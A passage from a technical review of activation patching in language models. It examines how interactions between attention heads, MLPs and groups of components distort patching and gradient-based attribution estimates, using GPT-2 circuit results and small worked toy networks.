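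One result is more encouraging for gradient-based estimates. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved a head's patched activation from clean to corrupted, the average interactions of six heads grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. Corrupting the bypass therefore changes each head's average slope by a similar amount all along the patch, so two gradients, one with the bypass clean and one with it corrupted, could recover most of the average interaction. An estimate from a single Hessian would also need the curvature to stay roughly constant along $\delta_{\text{rest}}$, which this experiment did not test.

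The table covers five of the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues identified. The measurements use the 1,000 prompt pairs with three new names. L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
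| L8H6 | Steers copying away from "John" | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| L10H7 | Pushes towards the wrong name | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but it falls to 12th place when heads are corrupted in the clean run, because the rest of the model makes up for most of its loss. L9H6 falls from 2nd to 142nd, because corrupting it in the clean run slightly helps the model. Corrupting either L8H6 or L5H5 in the clean run does serious damage, but restoring either one alone changes almost nothing, since the other heads are still processing a prompt with three different names and no repetition.

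Each ranking therefore misses a different part of the circuit. The nine heads that help detect the repeated name are all among the top 26 by noising effect, but only one of them, L5H5, is among the top 26 by denoising effect. Four backup heads that resemble the name-copying heads rank 4th to 12th by denoising and 15th to 128th by noising. A more accurate estimate of either effect would not fix this, because the missing information is the interaction.

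These averages also leave out a lot of variation across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Tasks with large and small interactions

The correlation between the two rankings shows how much interactions matter on a given task. If no head interacted with the rest of the model, the correlation would be 1.

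| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year ("from the year 1732 to the year 17") | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
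| Later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Prompts that differ more produce lower correlations, which is consistent with the bound based on the lengths of the patch directions. The very low correlations for larger models are harder to interpret, because those models have hundreds of heads with almost no effect on the task, and both rankings may order these heads almost arbitrarily.

Nearly identical prompts can also hide the mechanism under study. When the names are swapped, another repeated name replaces "John", so the heads that detect repetition respond almost the same way to both prompts. All four induction heads, including L5H5, then drop out of the top 26 by noising effect.

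Interactions are nearly absent in models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 such models from a benchmark for circuit discovery. In 99 of them, every component's interaction with the rest was below 0.00001 on every pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

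Tracr stores each program variable in its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. So a component and its bypass can interact only if some operation combines them, for example by comparing two counts. On most of these Tracr models, a method that always predicted zero interaction would get a perfect score, so good results on them are little evidence of how the method would do on a trained model.

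### Pairs and larger groups

A head's interaction with the rest of the model is a total, and it doesn't identify the other heads involved. To break it down, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define an interaction for any group $T$ of components. With the sign convention used for $I_{ij}$, it is

$$I_T = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, F(R),$$

where the sum runs over every subset $R$ of the group, including the empty one, and $F(R)$ is the metric after patching the components in $R$. For two components this is $I_{ij}$. For three, it is the part of the joint effect that remains after subtracting the three separate effects and the three pairwise interactions. The effect of patching any group $S$ is then exactly

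$$F(S) - F(0) = \sum_{i \in S}\big[F(i) - F(0)\big] + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq S \\ |T| \ge 2}} I_T.$$

This decomposition has no remainder, unlike a Taylor expansion, but the number of terms grows quickly with the number of components. Ten components have 45 pairwise terms and 968 terms for subsets of three or more. Second-order cross terms estimate only the pairwise terms.

In GPT-2 small, L8H6 and three similar heads are called the S-Inhibition heads. Their pairwise interactions are positive in all 36 pairs with the nine heads that detect the repetition, and negative ($-0.112$ to $-0.630$) in all eight pairs with the two heads that push towards the wrong name. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero for all 44 pairs. (These are serial pairs, whose four runs would form a square only with the downstream head clamped.) Yet L5H5, which detects the repetition, and L10H7, which pushes towards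 the wrong name, both have a positive total interaction with the rest of the model, so the totals alone could not have distinguished the two relationships.

The totals are also misleading for backup heads. Corrupting the three main name-copying heads together changes the effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 by less than 0.02 each, even though these heads behave like the name-copying heads and their negative totals suggest that they act as backups. L10H2 has a small total of $-0.07$, but its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the three main heads are corrupted. L11H2 changes most, from harming the prediction by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Its interaction with L9H9 alone is close to zero, so measuring only that pair would miss the change.

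In the later-year task, four of the six pairs among the first four MLPs have positive interactions, as all six would if each MLP simply relied on the ones before it. MLP 2 has negative interactions with both MLP 1 and MLP 3, so it partly duplicates the work of both neighbours. The signs were the same whether the researchers replaced an MLP's output with an average over corrupted prompts or with its output on one corrupted prompt.

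Interactions between large groups can be even larger. Corrupting the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The same reversal occurs on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. It happens because the 118 heads outside the circuit push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted. Corrupting them as well then raises the logit difference by 1.08, whereas corrupting them with the circuit intact lowers it by 1.44. The interaction between the two groups is therefore $+2.52$, which is larger in magnitude than the effect of corrupting the outside heads alone.

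Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already found a similar reversal when they disabled connections instead of heads. The reversal appeared when they replaced activations with those from a contrasting prompt, but not when they set them to zero. The size of an interaction therefore depends on what replaces the clean activation.

Large joint effects also appear outside GPT-2. *Accordion* (2026) studied a language model that runs some of its layers a second time. Skipping the second run of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time produced increases in loss that sum to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but skipping all three together raised the loss by only 8.07 thousandths. For four sets of three adjacent layers, the joint increase was 15% to 33% of the sum of the separate increases. For four sets of layers spaced further apart, it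 was 96% to 103%. At least in this model, the sum is a good estimate for layers spaced further apart but much too high for adjacent ones, so exact joint runs would be most useful for adjacent layers.

Even exact measurements of every pairwise interaction can mispredict the effect of removing a larger group. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the effects of removing features from a model of gene activity. On average, removing two features together had 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three from the same biological pathway had 59%. If each feature has an effect of 1 by itself, each pair has an effect of 1.48, which is an overlap of 0.52. Subtracting three such overlaps from 3 predicts an effect of 1.44 for the three features, or 48% of the sum. The measured 59% is an effect of 1.77, so the three-way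 interaction adds about 0.33. With these averages, a prediction from exact pairwise interactions alone would overstate the redundancy among three features.

### Every state of ten heads

With few enough components, researchers can run every combination. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, did this for ten heads of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They either left each head working normally or replaced its output with its average output on sentences with three different names, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. They ran every state on five samples of 30 prompts, which took about 21 minutes on one processor.

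These runs give each head's effect in 512 contexts, one for each combination of the other nine heads, and each pair's interaction in 256 contexts. The usual $I_{ij}$ covers only the context in which all the other heads are intact.

| Head | Effect with the other nine removed | Lowest effect in any context | Highest effect in any context |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | −0.052 | −0.271 | +0.534 |
| L9H6 | +0.153 | −1.214 | +0.191 |
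| L10H0 | −0.235 | −0.245 | +0.783 |
| L8H6 | +0.467 | +0.320 | +1.815 |
| L5H5 | +0.369 | +0.222 | +1.508 |

L8H6 and L5H5 help in every context, though by very different amounts. The three name-copying heads, L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0, help in some contexts and harm in others.

Aghilar and colleagues conclude that activation patching nearly misses L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 because these heads contribute little on their own. But they score each head by restoring it while the other nine are missing. The usual noising experiment removes one head from an intact model, and by that measure the same three heads rank 12th, 10th and 7th in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data. The finding by Aghilar and colleagues is therefore a good argument against relying on one context, but not against noising in particular.

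For each pair, Aghilar and colleagues report synergy, the largest positive interaction in any context, and redundancy, the size of the largest negative one. Some relationships have a consistent sign. Pairs of L5H5 and an S-Inhibition head average 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. L5H5 and L3H0, which both help detect the repeated name, have a synergy of zero and a redundancy of 0.226. Pairs of name-copying heads are mixed, with a synergy of 0.272 and a redundancy of 0.165. The paper's text describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but its results give them more synergy than redundancy. Both numbers are extremes over 256 contexts, so one unusual context can make either large.

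A single number per pair can miss how an interaction depends on other inputs. Suppose a function of three on-off inputs outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on, and 0 otherwise. With the third input off, the interaction between the first two is $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$. With the third input on, it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = +2$. Measuring in one context gives a large interaction but doesn't show that its sign can change, and averaging over both contexts gives zero. Aghilar and colleagues prove that some standard interaction scores give zero for every pair in this function, while others give each pair a value of $+\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$ that comes from the three-way interaction.

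They take this as a reason to replace signed scores with separate measures of unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. Adding the three-way term $I_T$ is a less drastic remedy that also works here, because it captures the flip in sign exactly. The problem therefore comes from stopping at pairs, not from using signed numbers.

Running every state soon becomes impossible as the number of heads grows. The full 26-head circuit has about 67 million states, so the method samples them for large sets. When it was applied to all 26 heads, the measured effect of L10H7 ranged from $-2.016$ to $+1.782$. The pairwise results agree in sign with those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Synergy is larger on average between the induction heads and the S-Inhibition heads, and redundancy is larger between the S-Inhibition heads and the heads that push towards the wrong name.

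### Choosing which runs to make

Researchers who know which part of a circuit interests them can avoid testing most combinations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removes a chosen group of heads and measures how much the effect of every other head grows. This takes two runs for each other head, however large the group is. The change in a head's effect is exactly the sum of its interactions with every subset of the removed group, so it includes the three-way and larger interactions that a table of pairs leaves out.

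They tested this on the backup heads of the Mary-and-John circuit. Removing the three main name-copying heads lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups too lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect in the intact model as a head that does nothing, so no score computed from those quantities can distinguish the two. In GPT-2 small, the best gradient score from the intact model identified the eight backups with an accuracy of 0.665, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The growth in exact effects scored 0.941. That score fell to about 0.40 when the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method was detecting backups for the original three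 heads and not a general response to damage.

But a gradient method did almost as well, at 0.938, once it compared scores computed from gradients before and after removing the name-copying heads. This is the patch-then-differentiate approach applied to a group of heads. Removing the group exactly seems to matter far more than measuring each candidate exactly afterwards, at least for ranking the candidates.

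### Correcting estimates with a few exact patches

The median-error correction from Zhang and colleagues is part of a method called Guided-AP. In their main test, it uses 256 exact patches for a layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B:

1. Compute every neuron's attribution patching score with one backward pass.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their scores into eight equal groups, pick eight at random from each group, and patch these 64 neurons exactly.
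3. Subtract each neuron's score from its exact effect and take the median of the 64 errors.
4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest scores.
5. Keep the exact effects of the 256 patched neurons, and add the median error to the scores of all the others.

This lowered the average error by 17% on the Mary-and-John task, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on factual questions, compared with spending the same running time on the top-ranked neurons alone. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the 256 top-ranked neurons instead nearly doubled the average error on two of the three tasks, because neurons with large scores have unusual errors.

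For average effects on factual questions, exact patches on 50 earlier prompts reduced error by 75% to 79%, without any patches on the new prompts. Using the same patches directly as estimates of the average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error. Zhang and colleagues link the method's failure on Qwen2.5-7B's Mary-and-John averages to biased sampling. They had patched each head mostly on prompts where its score was large, and the errors on those prompts differed from the errors on other prompts.

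They also compared Guided-AP with corrections based on Hessian-vector products. The table gives each method's total error as a percentage of the total size of the true effects, on 30 prompts per task.

| Method | Mary and John | Factual | Subject-verb agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47 | 1.83 | 1.40 | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of top-ranked neurons | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.91 | 1.3–2.6 |
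| One-step Hessian correction | 1.32 | 1.76 | 1.03 | 19 |
| Five-step Hessian correction | 1.31 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 169–170 |
| Integrated Gradients, 4 points | 1.31 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 73–74 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.72 | 1.3–2.7 |
| Exact patches of every neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53–125 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly, so the correction has no practical advantage for single neurons here. Batching may account for much of the difference. In a separate timing on another model, Zhang and colleagues ran patches 16 at a time and Hessian-vector products one at a time, and one product took about as long as 15 patches.

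The Hessian methods corrected only the 256 top-ranked neurons and left the other 14,080 at their original scores. Patching the top-ranked neurons exactly was only slightly more accurate than the five-step correction, so the correction came close to the best result possible from fixing those neurons alone. Guided-AP did better because it also applied a shared shift to the scores of the neurons it didn't patch. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the shared shift than against second derivatives, and a Hessian method could add the same shift.

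Hessian-vector products were sometimes better than exact patches for learning which heads to patch. On factual questions, with 128 exact patches per prompt, Zhang and colleagues learned which heads to patch from products with random signs. This reduced the error by 31% to 35% compared with patching the top-ranked heads, for the same projected total compute over 10,000 prompts. Learning from exact patches instead barely changed the error.

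Guided-AP does not estimate interactions between pairs, because each of its exact runs patches only one component. The same work contains evidence that this omission is serious for joint patches. For each head in Qwen3-8B on the Mary-and-John task, it compares the combined size of the head's cross terms (the square root of their summed squares) with the head's self-curvature. The median ratio of cross terms to self-curvature was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77 among all 1,152. If a head's cross terms were all the same size, a ratio of 77 would make each about 2.3 times as large as the head's self-curvature.

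Researchers could try the same approach on pairs by measuring a sample of interactions exactly and using the errors in their cross terms to correct those of the rest. A single shift for all pairs would probably work less well than it does for neurons, because the errors may depend on the roles of the two heads, as the sign of an interaction does in GPT-2 small. If so, each combination of roles would need its own sample.

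## Do gradients and patching measure the same interaction?

Correcting cross terms with exact measurements makes sense only if both measure the same quantity. They do for two heads in the same layer, because patching one doesn't change the other. In a serial pair, patching the upstream component also changes the downstream one, and researchers can handle that change in different ways. Their choice affects the size and even the sign of the measured interaction, including in networks with no curvature.

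### An interaction in a linear network

Suppose component A has activation $a$, and component B reads from A and has activation $b = 0.5a$. The metric is $a + 2b$, so A affects it both directly and through B. Both activations are 0 in the clean run, while $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ in the corrupted run.

Patching A and letting B recompute changes the metric by $1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$. Patching B alone changes it by 1. Patching both also changes it by 2, because the patch on B overwrites it with the value it would have computed anyway. The measured interaction is

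$$I_{AB} = 2 - 2 - 1 + 0 = -1.$$

Yet every second derivative of this network is zero, so the cross term and any average of Hessians are also zero, and no Hessian method can recover the $-1$. The $-1$ comes from double counting, not curvature. Half of A's effect of 2 passes through B, and patching B produces that same half, so adding the separate effects counts it twice.

Attribution patching has the same problem with groups. It gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, which sum to 3, but overwriting both changes the metric by only 2. Zhang and Wang write that a joint patch adds cross terms to the separate effects. These terms are the right second-order correction when patches add shifts to the activations, but when patches overwrite components in series, the sum of the separate effects can be wrong even at first order.

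### Three designs for a serial pair

There are three natural ways to run the experiment:

- Add a shift to each activation, as $F(t)$ does. With both shifts, B first recomputes to 0.5 and then receives its own shift of 0.5, so $b$ ends at 1.
- Replace activations and let B recompute when only A is patched. This is ordinary activation patching.
- Replace activations and clamp B at its clean value when only A is patched.

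The table gives the interaction under each design for the linear network and for two networks with an extra term. In all three, $b = 0.5a$ and the corrupted activations are 1 and 0.5.

| Metric | Additive shifts | Replace and recompute | Replace and clamp | Cross term of $F(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + 2b$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a + 2b + b^2$ | 0.5 | −1.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $a + 2b + ab$ | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

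The cross term of $F(t)$ approximates the interaction under additive shifts, and here it equals that interaction because the metrics are quadratic. The cross term agrees with clamping in two of the networks, but not with recomputing in any of them.

Recomputing gives $-1$ both with and without the product $ab$. In these examples, A causes all of B's change, so patching both components produces the same state as patching A alone. The recompute interaction is therefore minus B's own effect for any metric.

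The two replacement designs share three of their four runs and differ only when A is patched alone. Let $M$ be the metric with A patched and B recomputed, minus the metric with A patched and B clamped. This is the part of A's effect that passes through B, and it gives an exact relation:

$$I_{\text{recompute}} = I_{\text{clamp}} - M.$$

In the linear network $I_{\text{clamp}} = 0$ and $M = 1$. With the $ab$ term, $I_{\text{clamp}} = 0.5$ and $M = 1.5$.

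Additive shifts differ from clamping for another reason. Let $G(a,b)$ be the metric when an experimenter sets the two activations independently, and let $J$ be the matrix of first derivatives that describes how B responds to A. The cross term of $F(t)$ is

$$\delta_A \cdot G_{AB} \cdot \delta_B + (J\delta_A) \cdot G_{BB} \cdot \delta_B.$$

The part with $G_{AB}$ is the second-order estimate of the clamped interaction. The rest appears because A changes B's activation, and the metric may have a different slope at the new value. In the network with $b^2$, this second part accounts for the whole cross term of 0.5. An ordinary Hessian-vector product includes both parts. To estimate only the clamped interaction, the code has to cut the computation at B and treat B's activation as an independent input.

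These differences remain even when the prompts are very similar. If we halve both patch directions, the clamped interaction falls to about a quarter, but $M$ falls only to about half. On closely matched prompts, the recompute interaction of a serial pair can therefore consist almost entirely of the effect passing through B. The earlier bound based on the lengths of both patch directions doesn't apply to the recompute interaction, because the four runs don't form a square.

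*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) restates a similar result from a companion paper, for an attention head and the MLP in the same layer. Khemais edits the weights to remove part of each component's output, then compares the true result with an estimate that freezes the MLP's response to the head. The difference is a first-order term, equal to the MLP's derivative times the change in the head's output, plus a remainder bounded by the square of that change. Khemais calls the whole interaction second order, but in the formula only the remainder is.

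### Estimating the part that passes through B

Since $M$ has a first-order part, a method designed for connections can estimate it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines patching an edge as replacing a component's value for only one of the later components that use it. In the linear network, patching the edge from A to B leaves $a$ at 0 but moves $b$ to 0.5, which changes the metric by 1.

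Edge attribution patching estimates this effect for all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass, instead of a separate run for each edge (*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, 2023). *MIB* (2025) defines the score as the change in the upstream activation times the gradient of the metric with respect to the downstream component's input. Here the change is 1 and the gradient is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the score is 1. Subtracting this score from the clamped interaction of zero gives the measured $-1$.

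However, an edge score covers only the direct connection, because Kramár and colleagues define an edge's effect with all other components between its two ends held fixed. In GPT-2 small, L4H11 can influence L8H6 through the induction heads, and a score for the direct edge would miss that route. For a more complete first-order estimate, we can patch A, record how much B's output changes, and multiply that change by the clean gradient at B. A single patched run gives the change in every component downstream of A.

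The patch-then-differentiate method can estimate either kind of interaction, so two correct implementations can disagree. If researchers overwrite B and then differentiate with respect to A, the gradient can no longer flow through B. A's slope drops from 2 to 1, which gives the recompute interaction of $-1$. If they patch A and differentiate with respect to B, using the original patch direction, B's score is 1 before and after the patch, so the estimate is zero. If they recalculate the direction as B's corrupted activation minus its current one, B's score after the patch is zero and the estimate is $-1$ again.

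### What single patches leave undetermined

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time generally can't determine whether a head's measured effect still holds after an upstream head changes, because it produces too few combinations of the two heads' activations.

The linear network illustrates the problem. Suppose the true metric is

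$$a + 2b + \lambda a(b - 0.5a).$$

The added term is zero when B is patched alone, because then $a = 0$. It is also zero when A is patched and B recomputes, because then $b = 0.5a$. Single patches of any strength therefore give the same results for every value of $\lambda$, although the clamped interaction is $0.5\lambda$. In this example, overwriting both activations with their corrupted values also gives the same result for every $\lambda$, because those values satisfy $b = 0.5a$ too.

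Kadu and colleagues calculate how many such terms can exist. A cubic polynomial in two activations, A and B, has 10 coefficients. If B is a linear function of A plus a constant, single patches determine only 7 independent combinations of these coefficients, leaving 3 (30.0%) undetermined. With five components, the polynomial has 56 coefficients and single patches determine only 16 independent combinations, leaving 40 (71.4%) undetermined.

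The result depends on how A influences B. If the connection is a normalisation, a hidden polynomial must have degree at least 5. If it is a softmax over two keys or a sigmoid gate, no polynomial can be hidden. These proofs cover idealised connections and assume that one number represents each component and that patches can take any value in a continuous range.

To see whether the problem occurs in trained models, Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs on pairs of attention-layer outputs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Single patches always gave some evidence about every cubic term, but often only weak evidence about the interaction term that the connection between the layers would hide. In 171 of the 185 runs, that term's mean square was more than ten times larger on states reached by joint patches than on states reached by single patches. In 180 runs, this ratio was larger than for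 95% of randomly chosen terms. These counts don't estimate a rate for models in general, because the runs share prompts and tasks and the team had inspected the data before settling on this analysis. They also measure only how visible the term would be if the model contained it, not whether the model does contain it.

### Does a head's effect carry over?

To measure the interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues propose the four-point transport contrast. Let $G(u,v)$ again be the metric when an experimenter sets A's output to $u$ and B's to $v$, and let $a_0$ and $b_0$ be their clean outputs. The contrast is B's effect with A changed, minus B's effect with A clean:

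$$T_C = \big[G(u,v) - G(u,b_0)\big] - \big[G(a_0,v) - G(a_0,b_0)\big].$$

This is the replace-and-clamp interaction. Besides the ordinary single patches, measuring it takes two runs for each pair of replacements, one with both outputs replaced and one with A replaced and B clamped.

They tested GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, pairing four S-Inhibition heads (A) with the three main name-copying heads, or Name Movers (B). Using three prompts made 36 combinations of head pair and prompt, of which 31 ran without error and had enough variation in the metric to analyse. They ran 256 joint patches on each combination. The replacement outputs came from other prompts, at strengths from $-0.5$ to 1.5, where 0 is the clean output and 1 is the output from the other prompt.

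The contrast was small. Its root mean square was 0.00709 logits in the median combination, and its median share of the Name Mover's typical effect was 2.62%. It was larger in some individual states, reaching 17.4% of the typical effect in a typical combination and about 0.30 logits overall.

S-Inhibition heads are thought to act mainly by changing where Name Movers attend, and so what Name Movers write. Clamping the Name Mover's output to a chosen value also removes this route. The 2.62% therefore shows that later layers combine the two clamped outputs almost additively. It doesn't show that the heads work independently, and the recompute interaction between them could still be large.

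A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates confirmed that the contrast is small. In all eight templates, the median root mean square was below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the range of the Name Mover's effects across all tested patches. The template medians were between 0.519% and 0.882% of the range, and the highest value for any combination was 6.86%. Kadu and colleagues chose the 0.10-logit and 1% limits after seeing the first results. The 0.10-logit limit was more than ten times the original median, so staying below it is weak evidence. The 1% limit is stricter, but the range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment, so 1% of the range is roughly 6.5% of a typical effect.

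The comparison with control heads remains unresolved. The controls replaced the S-Inhibition heads with four heads from the first four layers that have no known role in the task. Their median contrast was 0.000233 logits, against 0.012 for the S-Inhibition pairs. But the preregistered rule required at least 90% of the combinations in each group to exceed ten times their numerical noise, and only 111 of 268 control combinations did, compared with all 281 S-Inhibition combinations. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads come from much earlier layers. The preregistered plan required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues still call the overall result exploratory.

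They also tried to predict the contrast from single patches. They represented each head's output by one number, fitted a cubic polynomial to the single-patch results and used it to predict the joint-patch results. The polynomial's median error on the contrast was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always predicting zero. For the joint metric values, the cubic model had an $R^2$ of $-439$ and a model without interaction terms reached 0.70, so the interaction coefficients had made the predictions far worse.

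Missing joint data explains much, but not all, of this failure. A cubic model fitted to joint patches had an error of 0.043 logits, much better than 7.45 but still worse than predicting zero. Using one number per head probably leaves out too much, and the true contrast is so small that even modest fitting errors exceed it.

### Rereading the interactions between serial heads

The linear example changes how we should interpret the 36 serial interactions between S-Inhibition heads and the heads that detect the repeated name, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues report as negative. These interactions are positive when expressed as $I_{ij}$, as is the interaction in the linear example if the patches lower the metric instead of raising it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let the later head recompute when they patch only the earlier one, but overwrite both heads when they patch the two together, so each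 interaction includes the effect that passes from the earlier head to the later one.

Heimersheim and Nanda call serial dependence an AND structure. The term describes the pattern of patching results, but readers could easily take it to mean that the model combines two signals nonlinearly. The sign of the interaction isn't evidence of such a combination, since a linear chain produces the same sign.

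In the strongest of these pairs, patching L5H5 lowers the logit difference by 1.082 on average, but only by 0.579 when L8H6 is already corrupted. If the clamped interaction is zero, the 0.503 difference (46% of the total) is the part of L5H5's effect that passes through L8H6. Patching L5H5 with L8H6 clamped at its clean output should then lower the logit difference by 0.579. Any other result would reveal an interaction that the effect passing through L8H6 can't explain. Such an interaction is plausible because L5H5 also feeds other S-Inhibition heads, whose signals combine with L8H6's in the Name Movers' attention.

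The opposite sign doesn't require curvature either. Patching L8H6 could make L10H7 push less strongly towards the wrong name, which would raise the logit difference through L10H7. The relation between the designs then gives a negative $I_{ij}$, as measured, even if the clamped interaction is zero. Similarly, MLP 2 in the later-year task could appear to duplicate MLP 1 because patching MLP 1 makes MLP 2 push harder towards the right answer. The measured interactions correctly predict what happens when researchers overwrite both components, but they don't distinguish a response by the downstream component from a nonlinear combination of the two outputs.

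Clamping would help with another ambiguity. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching results look the same whether A acts only through B, or acts directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Clamping B eliminates A's effect only in the first case.

This problem does not affect the interaction between a head and the rest of the model, because a patch on either the head's output or its bypass cannot change the other.

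### What to state before scoring an estimate

A study that compares an estimator with exact patching should specify how it computes both. For the exact runs, it should state whether a patch adds a shift to the activation or overwrites it, and whether downstream components recompute or stay clamped when only the upstream one is patched. For the estimator, it should state whether gradients pass through the downstream component and whether the estimator's patch direction is updated after the upstream patch. Without these details, a low score could mean that the estimator is inaccurate or that it correctly estimates a different interaction. The study should also state its sign convention.

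The range of patch strengths can distort comparisons too. Kadu and colleagues first compared single patches at strengths from $-0.5$ to 1.5 with joint patches at strength 1 only. In 105 of the 185 runs, joint patches seemed to constrain some interaction term less well than single patches did. When they gave both kinds of patch the same range, this happened in 9 runs. They recommend recording the internal activations as well as the metric, so that others can check which states an experiment reached.

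Small interactions also need a noise estimate, because each one is calculated from differences between the results of four runs, which are nearly equal. Kadu and colleagues estimate this noise by repeating the runs in reverse order with a different batch size, which changes only the rounding. Researchers should also report the error from predicting zero for every pair. For the clamped interactions between S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers, predicting zero had a lower error than both fitted models.

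Two of the toy networks can show which interaction an estimator's code computes. On $a + 2b$ with $b = 0.5a$, an estimator of the recompute interaction should return $-1$, while estimators of the additive-shift and clamping interactions should return 0. Adding $b^2$ to the metric distinguishes the latter two, because the additive-shift interaction becomes 0.5 and the clamping interaction stays 0.

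## Saturated attention and other flat regions

An estimator can target the right interaction and still miss most of it if the metric is flat around the clean run. This happens easily in attention. When a head scores one word much higher than the others, that word's attention weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so small changes in the scores hardly change the weights. A full patch can be large enough to shift attention to another word, but derivatives at the clean run reflect only the flat region around it.

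### One attention weight

Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Here $x$ is how far the word's score lies above the combined scores of the other words. Its first two derivatives are

$$\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma), \qquad \sigma'' = \sigma(1-\sigma)(1-2\sigma).$$

The slope and the curvature both contain the factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is close to zero when the attention weight is close to 0 or 1. The curvature is never larger than the slope, so a second-order correction adds almost nothing exactly where the first-order estimate fails.

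For example, if the metric is the attention weight and the clean score is 6, a patch that lowers the score by 8 reduces the weight from 0.998 to 0.119.

| Estimate at the clean run | Change in the weight |
|---|---|
| First order | −0.020 |
| Second order | −0.098 |
| Third order | −0.306 |
| Fourth order | −0.712 |
| Fifth order | −1.336 |
| Exact | −0.878 |

The fourth-order estimate is the closest only because the sums happen to pass the true value as they decrease. The fifth-order estimate of the weight is negative, and adding more terms doesn't help because the Taylor series diverges for a patch this large. The patch moves the score by 8, but the series around a score of 6 converges only within $\sqrt{36+\pi^2} \approx 6.8$, the distance to the nearest points where the sigmoid, extended to complex numbers, becomes infinite ($\pm i\pi$).

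Starting from the other end gives the opposite error. With a starting score of $-2$ and a patch that raises it by 8, the first-order estimate is 0.840, close to the true 0.878, but the second-order estimate is 3.40. The one-step correction produced this kind of overshoot on Pythia-410M, where Zhang and Wang report that a third-order expansion also failed. As they note, softmax is smooth enough for their error bound to apply, but the bound is too loose to help much here. With the sigmoid's largest third derivative, 1/8, it allows an error of 10.7 in a weight that must lie between 0 and 1.

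Their reliability score does better than the correction because it is a ratio, so it can be large even when the slope and the curvature are both tiny. In the first example it is 3.98, far above the threshold of 0.3. But a second path can bring the score below the threshold. If the same patch also lowers the metric by 0.5 through a purely linear path, the score falls to 0.15 and the component is not flagged, even though attribution patching gives $-0.520$ and the true effect is $-1.378$.

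Evaluating derivatives at more points along the patch solves the problem for a single component. The slope halfway along the patch gives $-0.840$, and five second-order steps give $-0.920$.

### Two patches on the same score

Now suppose that two components each lower the score by 4, so that $F(t_1,t_2) = \sigma(6 - 4t_1 - 4t_2)$. Either patch alone reduces the weight by only 0.117, because a score of 2 still corresponds to most of the attention. Together they reduce it by 0.878, so the exact interaction is $-0.645$. This interaction follows the OR pattern and makes up almost three quarters of the joint effect.

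| Estimate | Interaction |
|---|---|
| Cross term at the clean run | −0.039 |
| Cross term with both components corrupted | +1.28 |
| Cross term halfway along both patches | −1.28 |
| Patch one component, then differentiate | −0.41 |
| Integrated Hessians, both off-diagonal entries | −0.26 |
| Plain average along the shared path | −0.21 |
| Exact | −0.645 |

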